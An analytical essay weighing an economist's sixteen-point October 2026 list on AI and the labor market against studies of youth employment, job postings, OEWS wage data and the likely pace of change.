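Berger expected work to survive because people would remain better than machines at some things and because customers don't always want the cheapest option. Some rich people employ butlers, for example, though a butler is probably not the most efficient way to get anything done. Berger argued that as technology makes more things cheap, people with money to spare will pay extra for something that a person has made or done inefficiently.

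Simonsen compared this to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it. Berger replied that his own point was "purely a taste thing." If AI halves both the labor in a tax return and its price, then by Simonsen's logic, tax preparers keep their jobs only if customers buy at least twice as many returns. Berger's argument holds even if customers buy no more returns than before, because they can spend the savings on a restaurant meal or a private tutor.

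How many jobs this would support depends on three things. If customers have a total income of $Y$, spend a share $s$ of it on the labor of people in such services, and each worker earns $w$, the number of workers is

$$N = \frac{sY}{w}$$

If AI raises incomes by 20% and pay for human services workers rises by 20% too, the number of these jobs won't grow unless people spend a larger share of their income on human services. Berger's argument therefore depends on that share rising as people get richer. That is plausible, but he offered examples and no data. If the share doesn't rise, the number of jobs can grow only if pay in them falls behind everyone else's income.

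Berger also compared a Ferrari with a Honda Civic. Part of a Ferrari's appeal is that few people own one, so richer customers may bid up the price without creating many jobs. He left open how much labor such goods would need, and he didn't claim that a world with more butlers would be better.

### The list of October 2026

Berger (2026) set out his views in sixteen short points in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*. He began with "I'm not an AI expert," and claimed expertise only on the labor market in general. He thought none of the points were particularly original and planned to revisit them.

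Berger is reasonably confident, but not certain, that AI will not cause "persistent mass unemployment," which he defines as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009 to 2013 and longer lasting. Unemployment averaged about 8.7% in those five years, so his forecast would still be correct even if AI kept it at 7% for a decade, about three percentage points above its current level. He expects recessions to remain the main cause of changes in total unemployment.

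Earlier predictions of mass technological unemployment have failed. In 2015, a writer at the technology think tank ITIF bet that in June 2025 unemployment would be below 7.5% and labor force participation above 60%, as he recalls in *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026). He won, but AI couldn't do much office work for most of that decade, so the bet is weak evidence about the next decade.

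Berger is also reasonably confident that AI will cause a lot of gross disruption, meaning large and sometimes rapid changes in which jobs and industries employ people, even if total employment hardly changes. He expects many of the people affected to face lower wages and costly job changes. If AI destroyed five million jobs over five years and created five million others, the net effect on employment would be zero. The losses would average about 83,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.6 million layoffs in an ordinary month, so even this much disruption would barely show in JOLTS.

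He expects more of the change to happen within jobs than between them, as the same job comes to require different skills and tasks. Ahn and Carollo (2026) offer some support in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*. They found that since large language models arrived, workers with high AI exposure had become more likely to change activities within their jobs, relative to other workers. These workers' rates of finding and switching jobs had also fallen by more than other people's. Both kinds of disruption seem to be under way, but Berger's claim about which is larger remains untested.

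Berger asks anyone who predicts both very rapid growth and mass unemployment what people will do with all the extra output. He thinks naive forecasts give too much weight to what AI can produce and too little to what people will want. This is a good objection to forecasts that leave out demand altogether, but demand for output is not the same as demand for labor. The owners of AI systems could spend their profits on more data centers, which need few workers once they are running. Berger also says AI may already be affecting employment without automating anyone's job, through a shift from labor-intensive to capital-intensive sectors and through uncertainty, which can make employers put off hiring.

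Berger thinks AI's average effect on the labor market has so far been very small, though larger in a few fields, especially software development. He says AI has not touched large parts of the economy. Payroll records are broadly consistent with this. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of between 3.5 and 5 million workers at firms that use ADP, divides occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% for all workers. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by economists at the New York Fed, uses a stricter score that counts a task mainly if people already use AI to automate it. By that score, 40% of workers are in jobs with no exposure.

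Berger advises against trusting confident predictions about the future of the labor market, including his own. As published, his ninth point even more strongly recommends "trusting" confident predictions of rapid change in the near term. He appears to have left out the word "against," since the sentence otherwise contradicts the one before it.

### Young graduates

Berger thinks AI is probably contributing to higher unemployment among young college graduates, but that it can't explain all of the increase. His view is consistent with AI causing almost any share of the increase, so it would be more useful to estimate how large that share might be.

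The best-known evidence that it is substantial comes from the Stanford group. In an earlier version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. The August 2026 version has a simpler headline figure. Employment of people that age had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations since November 2022 and risen by about 10% in the other three, which gives a gap of

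$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx 0.19$$

or 19%. Because the two versions measure different things, the gap did not grow from 16% to 19%. Measured the new way throughout, it grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

These figures illustrate how gross disruption can exceed net disruption. Growth in the less exposed occupations offset most of the decline, and total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%. Some of that growth may have come from young people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs. If so, each of them widened the gap between the two groups twice, by lowering employment in the exposed group and raising it in the other.

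Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers. The decline came from reduced hiring rather than more departures, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. This is what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners' work. But the researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline, and two of their checks weaken the case. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 18 percentage points to 9. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points, not clearly different from zero, in a large national survey. The two sources agree closely only for professional, information and financial services.

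In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet blamed interest rates instead. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but their argument about timing is strong. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Fed began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT came out. Almost half the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI offered a version of ChatGPT for large companies.

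They also explained how a general hiring freeze could appear to target young workers. In an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, a year with no hiring or layoffs would reduce employment at ages 22 to 25 by 25%, because everyone gets a year older and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The older groups would stay the same size because younger colleagues move up into them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a good answer on interest rates. Their estimate barely changes when they control for each occupation's sensitivity to rates, although the measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and may not suit office work. Their answer on aging is less complete. They found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, where people start younger and the arithmetic of aging should matter less. They also judged that firms had cut hiring of exposed young workers by more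 than that arithmetic could explain.

The New York Fed economists tested the same question with job postings. Postings for occupations more exposed to AI began to fall behind before 2022. The trend didn't clearly shift again after ChatGPT's release, and the gap stopped growing after 2023. Within exposed occupations, postings for junior jobs did no worse than postings for senior ones. The economists concluded in Liberty Street Economics that AI might be contributing to the hiring slowdown but wasn't its main cause. Postings are an imperfect guide to hiring, since employers can advertise jobs they have little intention of filling.

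The gap in postings stopped growing after 2023, while the gap in employment kept widening into 2026. A lasting cut in hiring could explain the difference. If employers cut their hiring of 22-year-olds by a fifth and keep it at that level, employment at ages 22 to 25 is down 5% after one year and 20% after four, and then it stops falling. A drop in hiring that was complete by the end of 2023 could therefore keep the employment gap widening until about 2027 without any further effect from AI or anything else. The Stanford group counts the continued widening in favor of an AI effect, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. If the gap is still growing in 2028, this explanation will have failed.

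Berger's claim is about unemployment, which none of these studies measures. Fairlie and Wu (2026) measure it in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They used the CPS to follow people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree through June, July and August 2026, the months when new graduates look for work. Unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking raised the rate by nearly two points but didn't change the result. The comparison covers only the previous four years, so it could miss an effect that had already appeared by 2023 or 2024.

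Weak entry-level hiring has other explanations, including the Great Stay, which hurts newcomers whether or not AI could do their work. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that graduate unemployment in 2026 was related to remote work. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist David Deming argues that employers see less value in hiring a beginner who will work from home. In the same article, Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago cites a study of more than 21,000 firms in which those spending the most on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12%. Firms that buy a lot of AI may have been growing anyway, so this doesn't show that AI creates entry-level jobs, but it is hard to reconcile with AI rapidly replacing entry-level workers.

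The evidence is stronger for the second half of Berger's claim, that AI can't explain everything, than for the first. A role for AI is plausible, mainly because the decline is concentrated among beginners in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. No one has yet shown how much AI has added to graduate unemployment.

### Software developers and the trouble with aggregates

Berger finds it noteworthy that software developers' share of US employment has risen over the past year, even though AI has changed their work more than most. Three points later, he advises against inferring AI's effects from aggregate indicators such as employment in broad industries. These points are in some tension, because the same objection applies to an occupation, even though it is narrower than an industry. Developers' share might have risen even more without AI, and the total combines young developers with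 experienced ones.

The increase counts against the claim that AI has already caused a collapse in programming jobs, but it can't show that AI's effect has been small. The industry figures differ from the occupational ones. The Dallas Fed reports that employment in computer systems design has trailed the rest of the economy, while average weekly wages there have risen 16.7% since fall 2022, against 7.5% nationally. Berger has been working on articles about hiring and layoffs in technology and about AI adoption and job growth, but he wrote in late October that both were taking much longer than planned.

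Comparing more exposed occupations with less exposed ones avoids some of the problems with aggregate data but misses other effects. If investment in AI draws money away from businesses that employ many people, the workers who lose out may be in jobs with no AI exposure and would be counted as unaffected in the comparison.

### Wages and the OEWS survey

There is conflicting evidence on whether AI affects wages. The Dallas Fed found no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth across 205 occupations. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, found that moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of AI exposure was associated with 4.9% lower wages and no detectable change in employment. Their data came from Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), the government's survey of pay and employment in about 830 occupations. In September 2026 Berger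 devoted a newsletter item to "AI Exposure, Wage Growth and the Proper Usage of OEWS."

OEWS gives unusually detailed figures for a single date but is poorly suited to tracking change. According to the BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics Frequently Asked Questions*, each year's estimates combine six half-yearly rounds of the survey. The BLS pools them because three years of data cover 1.1 million workplaces and make the figures for small occupations much more reliable. It then uses a model to update the older wages.

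Estimates for consecutive years therefore share four of their six rounds. If pay in an exposed occupation began to lag last year, most of the data behind this year's estimate would predate the change, and the estimate would depend partly on the wage growth assumed in the model. Estimates three years apart share no rounds, but changes in how the BLS classifies occupations can still make them hard to compare. *OEWS Wages*, a guide from California's labor agency (EDD), discourages any comparison over time.

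These problems don't necessarily undermine Azar and colleagues' result. Slow-moving data would tend to hide a recent fall in wages, not produce a false one, and in a separate source they found larger declines of 8.7% in advertised wages and 10.8% in starting wages. The Stanford study, by contrast, found no obvious link between exposure and starting pay for young workers.

### How fast the change will come

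Berger expects the overall change to take years and probably decades. He imagines an irregular series of transitions, some of them fast, rather than every occupation changing slowly at once. He gives no reasons in his list for this timescale, which depends partly on the progress of AI, a subject on which he claims no expertise.

The argument that forecasters have underestimated AI starts with its rapid improvement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the share of problems AI systems solved on a software engineering benchmark rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. An estimate of how much programming AI could take over, based on what it could do in 2023, would have been far too low a year later. Employment studies have the same weakness because they describe what employers did with earlier systems. Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which workplaces used AI widely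 enough for its effect on new graduates to be detectable. If so, small effects up to 2025 are weak evidence about the next few years.

The case for slow change is that employers face obstacles to replacing staff with AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that a company must first secure its data, connect the AI to its existing systems and redesign the work. In the third quarter of 2025, only 12% of large businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. That figure is more than a year old, and it probably understated use even then. In another survey that summer, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 46% of American adults said they used large language models at work. Many employees had evidently started using AI before their employers reorganized anything around it. The New York Fed adds that a single task AI can't do may keep a whole job from being automated.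 It also reports that significantly more firms in its region were retraining workers in jobs exposed to AI than cutting back on hiring.

Faster AI progress could shorten these delays, since better systems may need less supervision and less redesign of the work around them, but it would not remove them all. Although Berger's forecast refers to "decades", it allows for a single occupation to shrink drastically in a year or two. Many large occupations changing that fast at the same time would be evidence against it.
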